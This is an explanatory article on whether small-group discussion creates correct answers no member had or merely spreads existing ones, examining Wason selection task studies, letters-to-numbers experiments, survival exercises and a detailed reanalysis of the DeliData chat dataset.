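# Does group discussion produce correct answers that no member had, or only spread the ones already there?

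## What would count as a gain from discussion?

In a common social psychology experiment on group problem solving, people answer a problem alone, discuss it in a small group, and then answer it again. The second answers are usually better than the first. One member may have had the answer from the start and passed it on to the others, or the discussion may have produced an answer that nobody had beforehand.

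Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2023) ran this design online for *DeliData*, a collection of 500 recorded group chats. Each participant saw a puzzle and submitted a solution. A chat box then opened, and the researchers encouraged the group to talk for five to seven minutes. Each participant then submitted a revised solution. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, used a variant in which students judged logical arguments alone, then had to agree on a single verdict in groups of three to five, then judged the arguments alone again. A joint verdict shows what the group would accept, while separate final answers show how many members changed their minds. Both versions need a record of each person's initial answer, because without it nobody can tell which answers were already in the group before the discussion.

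### The four-card problem

Much of the research uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

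A card needs to be turned only if something on its hidden side could break the rule. The A needs to be turned because it could have an odd number on the back, and the 7 because it could have a vowel. The K can't break the rule, which places no condition on consonants. The 4 can't either, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants behind an even number. The correct answer is therefore the A and the 7, and a solver is a member who gives that answer before the discussion.

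Most people leave out the 7. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules of this kind and compared the four selections that researchers most often report. The vowel with the even number, the well-known wrong answer, made up 39% of these selections, the vowel alone 36%, and the correct pair 19%. The 19% somewhat overstates how many people answered correctly, because the percentages leave out everyone who chose another combination of cards.

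Karadzhov and colleagues attribute the popularity of the 4 to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that agree with a claim, since a vowel behind the 4 would seem to support the rule. A simpler explanation is "matching", in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions. Ragni and colleagues counted at least fifteen theories of the task. The one that best fitted their data dates from 1970 and distinguishes levels of insight. People with no insight choose only cards that the rule mentions. People with partial insight consider all four cards, and may add the 7 to the A and the 4. People with complete insight choose only the cards that could prove the rule false.

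If that model is roughly right, someone who picks the A and the 4 is missing one idea that another person could state in a sentence. People use this idea without prompting in familiar settings. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. The puzzle is good for studying discussion because it is hard to solve alone but easy to explain.

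### Answers that members can prove to each other

Whether an explanation will persuade the group depends on the kind of question. Most of the field still uses the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's distinction between intellective and judgmental tasks. An intellective task has a correct answer that people can demonstrate by logic, mathematics or shared rules. In a judgmental task, such as a question of taste or policy, members cannot prove to each other who is right. Massolo and colleagues treat deductive problems as the model case of an intellective task, because a formal system determines whether a conclusion follows.

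Laughlin and Ellis, writing in 1986, set out what it takes for an answer to be demonstrable. Levine and Smith, in *Group Cognition*, restate their four conditions:

1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
2. They have enough information to work it out within that system.
3. At least one member knows the correct answer, and is both able and motivated to demonstrate it to the others.
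4. The others are able to recognise a correct answer when somebody presents it.

The selection task meets the second condition because the rule and the four visible faces are all the information anyone needs. It meets the first less clearly, because some people read "if there is a vowel, there is an even number" as also meaning "if there is an even number, there is a vowel". On that reading, all four cards could break the rule, so a person who wants to turn them all over is reasoning well about a different claim. Two members can then argue for some time before they notice that they interpret the rule differently.

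The third condition matters most here because it assumes that someone has already solved the problem. The four conditions explain how a group can come to accept a correct answer once a member has it, but not where the answer comes from when nobody does.

Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree that depends on the members' abilities and motivation as well as on the problem. Algebra problems are near the high end and jury verdicts near the low end. A verdict can be correct, since the defendant either did or did not commit the crime, but the evidence in the jury room often does not allow one juror to prove it to another. Experimenters usually have the same difficulty when they score a verdict, which is a practical reason why research on new correct answers relies so heavily on puzzles. It is also a reason for caution in applying the findings to juries and committees.

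### Benchmarks

Whether a group did well depends on what it is compared with. The most lenient comparison is with the average member. Karadzhov and colleagues use it, defining "performance gain" as the average score after discussion minus the average score before. A group can easily improve on this measure without any new thinking. If one member of a five-person group is right at the start and the other four copy the answer, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 100%.

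Partial credit makes the comparison more lenient still. Alongside all-or-nothing scoring, Karadzhov and colleagues use a finer scale that awards a quarter of a point for each card correctly selected or correctly left out. Choosing the A and the 4 scores 0.5, which is also the average from tossing a coin for each card. Choosing only the A scores 0.75. A group that drops the 4 during discussion but never adds the 7 therefore improves on this scale, although every member is still wrong.

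A second benchmark combines the members' initial answers, by majority vote for multiple-choice questions or by taking the mean for numerical ones. Researchers call people who work alone and have their answers combined this way a nominal group. Averaging can work surprisingly well. If the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, their average error is 30, but the mean of their guesses is 110, which is off by only 10. A discussion that also arrived at 110 would look like a success compared with the average member, but it would be no more accurate than averaging the initial guesses.

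Beating a majority vote is normally harder for a group than beating its average member, but only on questions that most people get right. On the selection task, it is a very weak test. If 9% of people solve the task, a majority of five randomly chosen people will have the correct answer less than 1% of the time.

The best-member benchmark, which is harder, compares the group with its most accurate member working alone. Psychologists call performance above that level an assembly bonus, or strong synergy. If the members have not first worked alone, researchers can use other people as the comparison. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) did this with a code-breaking task, comparing groups with the best of the same number of individuals. The best of five people will tend to outscore the best of two, so a comparison that ignored group size would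 favour the larger groups.

A group can show an assembly bonus, scoring higher than its best member, without anyone thinking of something new. Suppose one member can solve only the first of two puzzles and another can solve only the second. If the group accepts both solutions, it scores two while its best member alone scores one, even though members already had both answers before the discussion.

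The strictest benchmark is a new correct answer, meaning a correct final answer from a group in which no member had it before the discussion. On a single puzzle scored right or wrong, this is the only way a group can beat its best member, because a group that already includes a solver can only match that person.

### The chance that a group contains a solver

In many experiments, groups start discussing the problem immediately and the solo scores come from other people, so nobody knows which groups had a member who could have solved it alone. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) calculated how many groups should have had such a member in a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw. Shaw had given river-crossing and disc-moving puzzles to students singly and in groups of four, and credited the groups' advantage to the interaction among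 members. Lorge and Solomon asked how large an advantage the groups would have had if interaction contributed nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that one person solves the problem alone. That person fails with probability 1 − *p*. If a group consists of *n* people drawn at random, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the group contains at least one solver is whatever remains:

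1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If groups adopt the correct answer whenever at least one member has it, a rule known as "truth wins", this is also the share of groups that should succeed. Hoppe tested the model in the dissertation *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* and describes it as a baseline, since groups can outdo individuals just by containing more people, even if interaction doesn't help.

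For the selection task, a suitable value of *p* is 0.09, the solo success rate that Massolo and colleagues cite from an experiment by Moshman and Geil. The probability that five people all fail is then 0.91 to the fifth power, or about 0.62, so the chance that at least one of them solves it is about 38%. For six people, the chance is about 43%. So about two groups in five should solve a puzzle that fewer than one person in ten can solve alone, even if discussion only spreads a solver's answer to the rest of the group.

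When the success rate of many groups lies clearly above this line, they have done more than adopt a member's answer, provided that *p* comes from comparable people. The proviso carries a lot of weight, as the same calculation shows with the 19% from Ragni and colleagues in place of 9%:

| Group size | Chance of a solver if *p* = 0.09 | Chance of a solver if *p* = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 47% |
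| 4 | 31% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 65% |
| 6 | 43% | 72% |

A 55% success rate among five-person groups would be higher than one estimate predicts and lower than the other predicts. Small samples also make the solo rate hard to estimate. Shaw had 21 people working alone, and none of them solved the second puzzle. If *p* were really zero, no group of any size should contain a solver, so even one group's success would seem to come from discussion. But if the true solo rate were 10%, a sample of 21 would still contain no solvers about one time in nine.

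A result on or below the line can hide discoveries, because other groups may have lost right answers. The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the shortfall between what a group's members are capable of and what the group achieves, whether because they coordinate badly or because they stop trying. This can happen when a solver stays quiet or the others talk the solver down. If 38 of a hundred five-person groups have a solver, and eight of those reject the right answer while eight of the other 62 discover it, the total is still 38, as it would be if every group with a solver had succeeded and no other group had. Lorge and Solomon set this possibility aside for Shaw's groups, where they did not expect an "unable majority" to stop an able minority. That assumption is less safe on the selection task, where the most popular answer is wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem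 by recording initial answers and looking separately at the groups without a solver.

Success above the line also needs interpreting, and Lorge and Solomon offered a second model for it. Some problems have stages, and a group can succeed if one member can solve the first stage and another the second, even if nobody can solve both. They suggested that in one of Shaw's river-crossing puzzles, the first stage is to see that the boat, which holds three, must at one point carry only a husband and his wife, and that the rest is routine.

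The selection task allows something similar. One person picks only the A, correctly leaving out the 4. Another picks the A, the 4 and the 7, correctly including the 7. Neither has solved the task, but between them they have made the correct decision about every card.

A group could succeed much more often than under the simpler model if it combined pieces of the answer that its members already had. If the task had two independent stages of equal difficulty, a solo success rate of 9% would mean that 30% of people could manage each stage, since 0.3 times 0.3 is 0.09. In a group of five, at least one person could manage a given stage 83% of the time, and the group could cover both stages 69% of the time, compared with 38% under the simpler model. The 69% is an illustration and not a forecast, because Ragni and colleagues found that people do not choose each card independently of the others.

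### Selecting answers or building them

The first of two accounts of the improvement is that discussion selects and spreads existing answers. Somebody is right at the start and gives reasons, and the others see that the reasons are good. Mercier (2025) writes in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that groups can outperform individuals when the members with the best ideas convince the rest. Discussion matters on this account because a correct answer that nobody defends may not spread. But the group is limited to the answers its members bring, so a group in which nobody starts with the correct answer should nearly always stay wrong.

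On the second account, discussion spreads existing answers and also produces new ones. For example, an objection to the 4 might lead someone to ask what could count against the rule, and the 7 might come up only after that question. If this happens often, new correct answers should appear in a sizeable share of the groups that started without a solver, and transcripts should show members reaching steps that were in nobody's initial answer. Pooling falls between the two accounts because the complete answer is new to everyone in the group, but some member already had each part of it.

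To show that discussion can produce correct answers, a group must reach one that no member had beforehand. That alone isn't enough, because discussion also gives people several more minutes with the cards, and someone who looks at them again may notice the 7 without anyone's help.

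## Do groups do better than their best member?

Moshman and Geil (1998) found one of the largest gains from discussion on the selection task. In their experiment, 32 undergraduates worked alone and 111 worked in 20 groups of five or six. Three of the 32 individuals (9%) chose the right two cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75%).

Ten of the groups began discussing the problem straight away, and seven of them reached the correct answer. In the other ten, each member answered alone before the discussion, and eight groups were correct. A difference of one group does not show that thinking alone first helps.

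If truth wins, meaning that a group succeeds whenever at least one member can solve the problem alone, then at a solo success rate of 9%, 38% of five-person groups and 43% of six-person groups should succeed, or about eight of the 20 groups in this mix. The other 12 groups would have had no solver, and about seven of them would have had to find the answer during the discussion. According to Massolo and colleagues, the experiment's conclusion was that the gain came from reasoning together, not from imitation or pressure among members.

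Combining different members' parts of the answer could account for nearly all of the gain. If the task again had two equally hard stages that different members could solve, 69% of five-person groups and 78% of six-person groups would succeed, or about 15 of the 20 groups. The close match is partly luck, since the data don't show that the stages are equally hard or independent. Still, groups could do this well without anyone having an idea that was new to the whole group.

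The solo rate is also uncertain, because only three of the 32 people working alone solved the problem. If the true rate were 22%, truth wins by itself would predict a group success rate of 75%, and a sample of 32 would contain three or fewer solvers about 6% of the time. That is unlikely but plausible, since other experiments have found solo rates near 20%.

One of these is a Japanese experiment that Mercier and three colleagues published in 2016. Massolo and colleagues give its results as 20% correct for individuals and 63% for groups. These figures are close to the American ones, but the Japanese groups could have reached 63% just by adopting solvers' answers, since truth wins predicts 59% for groups of four and 67% for groups of five when the solo rate is 20%. In an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu, individuals scored 9% and groups 50%, which is above the truth-wins prediction for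 any group of up to six. The gain over individuals is therefore well replicated, but the evidence that groups do more than spread a solver's answer varies between experiments.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (2015), Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the selection task and then estimate how well individuals and groups would do on it. They used samples that included Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much discussion helps, even after the researchers had explained the correct answer or the participants had solved the task in groups.

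The selection task may be an unusually favourable case, however. In the first of their two studies, Massolo and colleagues asked 119 students to judge eight logical arguments alone and another 120 to judge them in groups. Individuals got an average of 5.7 right and groups 6.1. Some of the arguments were valid but had an unbelievable conclusion, such as that some wolves fly. Individuals judged these correctly 53% of the time and groups 69%. If groups had always chosen the correct answer when at least one member had it, even groups of three would have reached 89%.

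Groups may have fallen short partly because people can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing, and a lucky guesser has no argument to offer the others. Groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (50% against 61%). The analysis counted every group member separately even though members shared one answer, so this difference is less certain than its reported significance suggests.

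### Breaking a code together

The letters-to-numbers task allows finer comparisons than a puzzle scored right or wrong, because it measures how quickly people reach the solution. Laughlin, Bonner and Miner introduced it in 2002. The experimenter secretly assigns the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the participants try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, used the same instructions and allowed up to ten trials. A trial runs as follows:

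1. The participants propose a sum in letters, such as A + B.
2. The experimenter gives the answer, also in letters.
3. The participants guess the value of one letter, such as A = 3, and the experimenter tells them whether they are right.
4. They either propose a complete code or go on to the next trial.

In a group, the members have to agree on each sum and each guess before they submit it.

Suppose A is 3, B is 8 and F is 1. The experimenter's answer to A + B is then FF. Two different digits never add up to more than 17, so a two-digit answer has to begin with 1. The group now knows that F is 1 and that A and B add up to 11. If it then correctly guesses that A is 3, it can work out that B is 8, and it has identified three letters in a single trial.

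Longer sums can reveal more. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45 whatever the code is, so asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. A person who keeps adding two letters at a time will usually need more trials. Choosing an informative sum takes a different kind of thinking from working out what an answer implies, and a group can benefit if different members are good at each.

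Laughlin and his colleagues found in 2002 that groups needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) varied group size. Groups of three, four and five all beat the best of as many individuals and proposed more complex equations. Pairs needed more trials than these larger groups, which did not differ from each other. The study therefore concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individual on problems of this kind.

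Wiley and Jensen found the same pattern with 90 students, who worked in ten groups of three, in 15 pairs, or alone. As a benchmark for the groups of three, they sorted the 30 students who had worked alone into nominal groups of three consecutive participants and took the one in each who had needed the fewest trials. These best individuals averaged 8.5 trials, compared with 6.7 for the real groups. Real pairs and the best of two individuals both averaged 8.87. Going from two people to three lowered the benchmark by about a third of a trial and the real groups' average by more than two trials.

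Part of the advantage seems to come from checking. If a group has already learned that A + B = F, it gains nothing by asking for F − B. Among people working alone, 60% wasted at least one trial this way, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. There is firmer evidence that groups of three chose better equations. Their equations and guesses made it possible to identify an average of 1.64 letters per trial, compared with 1.18 for the best of three individuals.

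Wiley and Jensen suggest that a third member makes people examine both the majority and the minority position more critically. Another possible reason is that two people who disagree have nobody to break the tie, so one may simply give way. Groups of three may also make better use of a skilled member. Wiley and Jensen counted students as skilled in mathematics if they could solve an algebra problem about two trains. Groups of three with one skilled member did better than skilled people working alone, while pairs with one skilled member did no better than the average person working alone. But only four of the three-person groups had exactly one skilled member, too few to settle the matter.

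*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* reached a similar conclusion using the climate stabilisation task, which asks how far emissions must fall for atmospheric carbon dioxide to stop rising. Most people underestimate the cut. Ten minutes of discussion significantly raised the success rate in groups of four, but the improvement in pairs was not statistically reliable. The researchers tested whether groups had improved only because their size gave them more members who knew the answer, and rejected that explanation. They concluded that talking and hearing several points of view had helped the groups see what was wrong with incorrect reasoning.

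The letters-to-numbers results are some of the best evidence for an assembly bonus. No member can know the code at the start, because the necessary information comes only from the experimenter's answers, so the group cannot succeed by copying a member's initial answer. But the solution consists of many small steps, and different members may have the best idea on different trials. A group that always recognised the best suggestion could beat any one person without producing a suggestion that its members would not have thought of alone.

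### The best member overall and the best on each question

The same issue arose in a dispute about classroom tests. In 1989, Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported on 222 student teams in courses on organisational behaviour. The students took tests alone and then again as teams, and the scores counted towards their grades. Ninety-seven per cent of the teams scored higher than their best member had alone. This would make discussion a very reliable source of new knowledge only if nearly all the teams had worked out answers that none of their members knew.

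It does not have to mean that, as a test with six questions and three students shows:

| Question | Correct when working alone | Majority vote | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | Right | Right |
| 2 | Ana, Cleo | Right | Right |
| 3 | Ben, Cleo | Right | Right |
| 4 | Ana, Ben | Right | Right |
| 5 | Cleo | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Nobody | Wrong | Wrong |
| Score | 3 each | 4 | 5 |

The best member scores three, a team that votes on each question scores four, and a team that adopts the right answer whenever any member has it scores five. Both teams beat their best member, but neither gets right a question that all three students got wrong.

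Tindale and Larson made this objection in 1992. Michaelsen and his colleagues had identified the best member by total score, but Tindale and Larson argued for comparing scores question by question. By that standard, only a correct answer to question 6 would put the team above its best member.

The two definitions answer different questions. A teacher deciding whether to rely on a team or on its top student should compare total scores, and the teams in the 1989 study clearly outscored their top students. But total scores cannot show whether the teams' discussions produced any new answers.

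The overall benchmark can also be too harsh, because the best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose three equally able people take a ten-question test, and each has an even chance of getting any question right. Each will score five on average, but the highest of their three scores will average about 6.3. A team that scores six would then appear to fall short of its best member, even though no member was better than the others. On a second test, the "best member" would probably drop back to about five, while the team might score six again. This matters more on shorter tests, and it is one reason why failing to beat the best member is weak evidence that discussion did harm.

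### When groups fall short

Strong synergy is much rarer when members cannot prove their answers to each other. In a typical survival exercise, members imagine that their plane has crashed in northern Canada and rank 12 items by how useful they would be. Researchers score each ranking by adding up how far each item is from its place in an expert ranking. A member may be right that an item belongs near the top but has no way to prove it during the exercise.

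In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) ran this exercise with 48 groups of about three Romanian students. The students ranked the items alone first, so each group could be compared with its own members. On average, the groups did no better than their average member and 5.5 points worse than their best, on a scale where a completely reversed ranking would be 72 points off.

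The researchers tested whether a different way of making decisions would help. They told some groups to agree on every item and others to identify their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking. The remaining groups received one of these rules indirectly, through a story. One story described ants that reinforce the trail of whichever ant has found food, and groups that read it then had 15 minutes to devise a rule. On average, groups did no better than their best member in any of the four conditions.

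A second experiment used a similar exercise about a crash on the moon, with 79 groups of Dutch students. This time the groups were on average level with their best member and almost ten points better than their average member:

| How the group decided | Number of groups | Average difference from best member |
|---|---|---|
| Any way it liked | 21 | −2.5 |
| Its own rule, with the aim of beating the best member | 21 | −1.4 |
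| Agreement on every item | 18 | +1.4 |
| A rule based on the ant story | 19 | +3.1 |

The data do not fully support Meslec and colleagues' conclusion that the ant story is the most effective route to strong synergy. Groups that read the story did significantly better than groups that chose their own methods, but the overall test across the four conditions was not significant. The scores also varied so much that 19 groups could easily average 3.1 even if such groups were really no better than their best member. The experiment does show that merely telling a group to beat its best member achieves little.

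A group could get a positive score without any new thinking, because errors can cancel out in a compromise ranking, as they do when guesses are averaged. In the Dutch experiment, groups were less likely to surpass their best member when that person was very accurate, presumably because there was less left to improve.

An earlier study, *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* (Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin, 2013), compared collaborative groups, in which everyone takes part in the decision, with consultative groups, in which one person decides after hearing the others. According to Meslec and colleagues, collaborative groups came closer to the level of their most rational member, but on average the groups did not exceed it.

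The difficulty of the task may also matter. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms, satisfying as many preferences as possible without breaking rules about, for example, who may live next to whom. The researchers made the task harder by adding students, rooms and constraints. Participants first did the task alone and later in teams, according to *Empirica*, a paper on the software behind the experiment. Team members could exchange text messages and move different students at the same time.

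On complex versions, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions, they had no such advantage in efficiency. Efficiency here means the quality of the solution relative to the time it took, so a group can be more efficient than every individual without finding a better room plan than its best member would have found. Dividing the work helps more when there is more of it, and on an easy problem members may spend more time coordinating than they save.

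A smaller study of the same task found the opposite pattern. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) had students work alone or in groups of three over video calls. On easy problems, groups achieved the maximum score and individuals 94% of it. On hard problems, groups reached 90% and individuals 94%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Nederhand and colleagues suggest that some members may have left the work to others, since one person in each group shared a screen and moved the icons for everyone.

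This is only weak evidence against the 2021 result. The study had only seven groups at each level of difficulty, and the analysis treated their 21 members as separate observations. The researchers did not measure time, so they could not calculate efficiency in the same way. They also compared the groups with the average individual, not the best. But the study suggests that the benefit of a group on hard problems depends on whether its members can all work at once.

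A much larger experiment, reported in *The Task Space* (2026), shows how much the answer varies between tasks. Researchers chose 20 tasks from a collection of 102, made easy, medium and hard versions of each, and recruited 1,231 people to work alone or in groups of three or six. They compared the real groups with nominal groups made up of people who had worked alone. Real groups did better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, and in 93% of the combinations of task, difficulty and group size. They beat the nominal group's best member on only five tasks, and in 26% of the combinations. Depending on the conditions, real groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

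The effect of difficulty varied by task. On the room-assignment task, groups' advantage over the average individual grew as the problems got harder, as in the 2021 study, but groups did not beat the best individual overall. On a version of the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, groups did relatively worse as the difficulty rose. Someone who studied only one of these tasks could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion about difficulty.

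The researchers then fitted a statistical model to 15 of the tasks to predict the size of the group advantage from each task's features, and tested it on the other five. The most useful predictor was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words, where anyone can easily check a proposed solution, and poorly on moral dilemmas. They beat the best individual at one creative task, making words from a set of letters, but not at another, writing advertisements. A group can check a word immediately, but its members may argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is appealing. With only 20 tasks, which differ in many ways at once, this is evidence of an association, not proof that demonstrability causes the advantage.

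Some groups beat their best member more because they have more people than because those people talk. When asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three equally productive people working separately would produce three times as many ideas as one person if their lists did not overlap. On a task like this, a group can clearly beat its best member and still produce fewer ideas than its members would have produced in total by working separately.

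## How often does a group find an answer that no member had?

DeliData, the collection of 500 online chats about the selection task, records what each person answered before the chat, so it can show when a group finds a correct answer that no member had. Karadzhov and colleagues found that in 43.8% of the groups that ended with at least one correct answer, nobody had been right at the start. This is a share of the successful groups only. Among all groups that started without a correct answer, probably about one in three found it, under a generous definition of success.

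### How the chats worked

The researchers first ran a pilot with 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department. They recruited the other 482 groups through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Workers had to live in the US, Canada, the UK, Ireland or Australia, pass a simple reading test, and have a good record on at least 1,000 earlier jobs. The software put new arrivals in a waiting room. Once three people were there, a one-minute timer started, and up to two more could join before the puzzle began.

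Each worker earned two dollars for finishing and another dollar for a right answer. The groups did not have to agree, so a member who was sure of an answer had no reason to give it up just to reach agreement, but also earned nothing extra by persuading the others. The instructions warned that most people get the puzzle wrong, which may have made workers more willing to abandon their first answer.

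Karadzhov and colleagues collected 642 conversations through Mechanical Turk and discarded 160 of them, about a quarter, because they were too short, were of poor quality, or had too few active participants. The results therefore describe groups that did discuss the puzzle, with an average of 28 messages per chat. Groups that only had the opportunity to talk might do worse.

Even in the remaining chats, not everybody took part. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the human discussions to compare them with simulated ones. Shao found that about a fifth of participants never posted a message. This probably explains why Shao counts 1,974 participants in the whole collection (3.95 per group), while Karadzhov and colleagues count 1,579 (3.16 per group). The difference is 395, or about a fifth of 1,974.

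### More correct answers than persuasion can explain

The share of participants who chose exactly the right two cards rose from 11% before the chats to 33% afterwards. Among the pilot volunteers, it rose from 19% to 57%, but there were only 18 pilot groups.

Persuasion alone could have almost tripled the share of correct answers, so the tripling is not strong evidence of discovery. With 11% solvers and an average of 3.16 members per group, about 31% of groups should contain a solver. If every solver had convinced the whole group, and no other group had found the answer, the same share of participants would have ended up right.

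However, when exactly one member had been right at the start, at least one other member came round to the right answer in only 35% of the chats. The rise from 11% to 33% means that about 350 more people were right after the chat than before it. Roughly 135 groups should have had exactly one solver, and 35% of those is 47 groups. Even if the solvers in these 47 groups had convinced everyone else, they would have added only about 100 correct answers. The few groups with two or more solvers could have added a few dozen more. So probably more than half of the people who newly got the answer right were in groups where nobody had started with it.

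Karadzhov and colleagues report that solvers also changed to a wrong answer in 20 of the 500 chats (4%), and conclude that this was considerably rarer than changing to the correct answer. But only about 160 groups had a solver, so a solver gave up the right answer in roughly one in eight of the groups where this was possible.

They also report that 21.2% of the conversations (106 chats) started and finished with the same number of correct submissions, and infer that the participants in them had not convinced anyone. This can hardly include every group whose number of correct answers stayed the same, because many groups had no correct answers before or after the chat. In Shao's exact rescoring of 100 groups, 55 were unchanged (41 improved and four got worse). The 106 chats would make more sense as the groups that had a solver but gained no further correct answers. That would be about two-thirds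 of the groups with a solver, which fits the finding that 35% of lone solvers convinced somebody.

### What the 43.8% leaves out

The 43.8% in *What makes you change your mind?* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) is a share of successful groups, meaning those in which at least one person gave a correct final answer. It excludes every group that started without a solver and stayed wrong, so it cannot be the success rate of groups that started without one.

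Suppose 1,000 groups start without a solver, meaning a member who already has the answer, and 44 of them find it. Another 56 groups start with a solver, and all of them give the correct answer. Of the 100 successful groups, 44% started without a solver, even though fewer than 5% of such groups succeeded. If only 50 groups had started without a solver and 44 had succeeded, their share of the successes would still be 44%, but their success rate would be 88%.

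Karadzhov and colleagues do not report how many groups started without a solver, but their other figures allow an estimate:

1. The chance that a group of 3.16 people contains no solver is 0.89 to the power of 3.16, or about 69%. That makes about 346 of the 500 groups without a solver and 154 with at least one.
2. Most groups with a solver would still have had a correct answer at the end, because the solver usually kept it. Solvers gave up the right answer in 20 chats, so between 134 and 154 of these groups should have succeeded.
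3. Groups with a solver made up 56.2% of the successful groups. There must then have been between 238 and 274 successful groups in all, of which about 104 to 120 had started without a solver.
4. Dividing these by 346 gives a success rate of 30% to 35%.

The weakest step is the first, which assumes that solvers were spread randomly across groups of average size. Shao's paper provides a check on that assumption. Of the 100 rescored groups, 33 had at least one solver, and using that proportion in the same calculation raises the estimate slightly, to between 34% and 38%.

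Shao's exact scores also set an upper limit on how often groups that start without a solver find the answer. Any group that goes from no correct answers to at least one counts as improved on these scores. Of the 100 groups, 41 improved, as did 35.8% of the other 400, for a total of about 184. If all 184 had started without a solver, about 55% of such groups would have succeeded. But in about 50 of them, the improvement probably came from a lone solver convincing someone. Excluding those groups lowers the rate to about 40%.

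The true figure is therefore probably between 30% and 40%. An exact count should be possible, because the public files contain each person's initial and submitted answers, according to *DeliData Dataset*, which describes the files.

Discarding 160 conversations may also have raised the success rate. If the usual share of them were groups without a solver, and none of those groups found the answer, including them would lower the rate to about a quarter. This assumption is pessimistic, and some of the discarded conversations had only one participant, so they were not group discussions.

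### One correct member or a correct group

In this estimate, a group succeeds if at least one member ends up with the right answer, even if the others rejected it or never heard it. This is a reasonable test of whether a new answer appeared, but it is much easier to pass than one that requires the group to agree.

Small individual improvements can produce a high success rate by this standard, even if nobody learns anything from anyone else. If each person who was wrong at first had a 12% chance of being right the second time, independently of the others, a third of groups of 3.16 people would end up with at least one correct answer. Finding out whether people improve that much on their own requires a comparison with people who answer twice without talking.

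It is hard to establish how many groups agreed on the right answer, because the DeliData files record each person's latest selection, and a silent member's old selection can make a group appear divided. Using these records, Shao found that 24 of the 100 rescored groups ended in complete agreement, 11 on the correct cards and 13 on wrong ones. Counting only answers that people submitted after the chat, 52% of 98 groups agreed. In the 45 groups where everybody had posted at least one message, 51% agreed.

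Agreement among those who took part was therefore about twice as common as the running record suggests. It was still far from universal, and many groups that agreed chose a wrong answer. A study that counted only unanimous correct answers would probably report a much lower success rate for the same discussions.

### The groups that "improved"

Karadzhov and colleagues also report that 318 of the 500 groups (64%) performed better after the discussion. For this figure, they used their partial-credit scale and counted a group as improved if its members' average score went up. They describe this as finding a better solution than the members had found individually, which could be misread as meaning that 64% of groups beat their best member.

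A group's average score can rise without the group finding an answer that no member had. Suppose two members choose the A and the 4, and a third, who chose only the A, persuades them to drop the 4. The average rises from 0.58 to 0.75, which is the score the third member already had.

Larger groups also gained more on this measure. Pairs went from an average of 0.60 to 0.69, and groups of three or more went from 0.59 to 0.72. Karadzhov and colleagues conclude that discussion among several people led to the greater improvement. But larger groups are also more likely to include someone who starts with a good answer, so the difference does not show that they found more answers that no member had.

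Shao's rescoring shows how much depends on the measure. When only the exact pair of cards counted as correct, 41% of the 100 groups improved. When Shao gave credit for partly correct answers, 77% of the same groups did. This second measure, known as the Jaccard index, takes the number of cards that a person's selection shares with the correct pair and divides it by the number of different cards in the two sets combined. The results for some common selections are as follows:

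| Cards selected | Exact match | DeliData's partial credit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A, 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All four | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two partial measures sometimes give different results on whether a person has improved. Someone who starts with the A and the 4 and then chooses every card scores higher on the Jaccard index, but not on DeliData's scale. Whether this is progress is debatable, since the person now includes the 7, but perhaps only because turning everything over feels safe.

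Exact scoring avoids these problems, but the 41% includes groups in which a member who had already solved the task convinced someone else, so it is not a rate of discovery. Partial scores cannot show how often a group found a correct answer that no member had. They may still help trace how people approach the solution, since someone who has added the 7 is closer to understanding the rule than someone who has not.

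### Counts from other experiments

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives exact counts of groups without a solver. Its definition of success was much stricter, because groups had to reach a consensus and an answer counted as correct only if it came with a correct justification. The study also excluded groups in which a member had started with the right answer but no good reason for it, so that lucky guessers were not counted as solvers.

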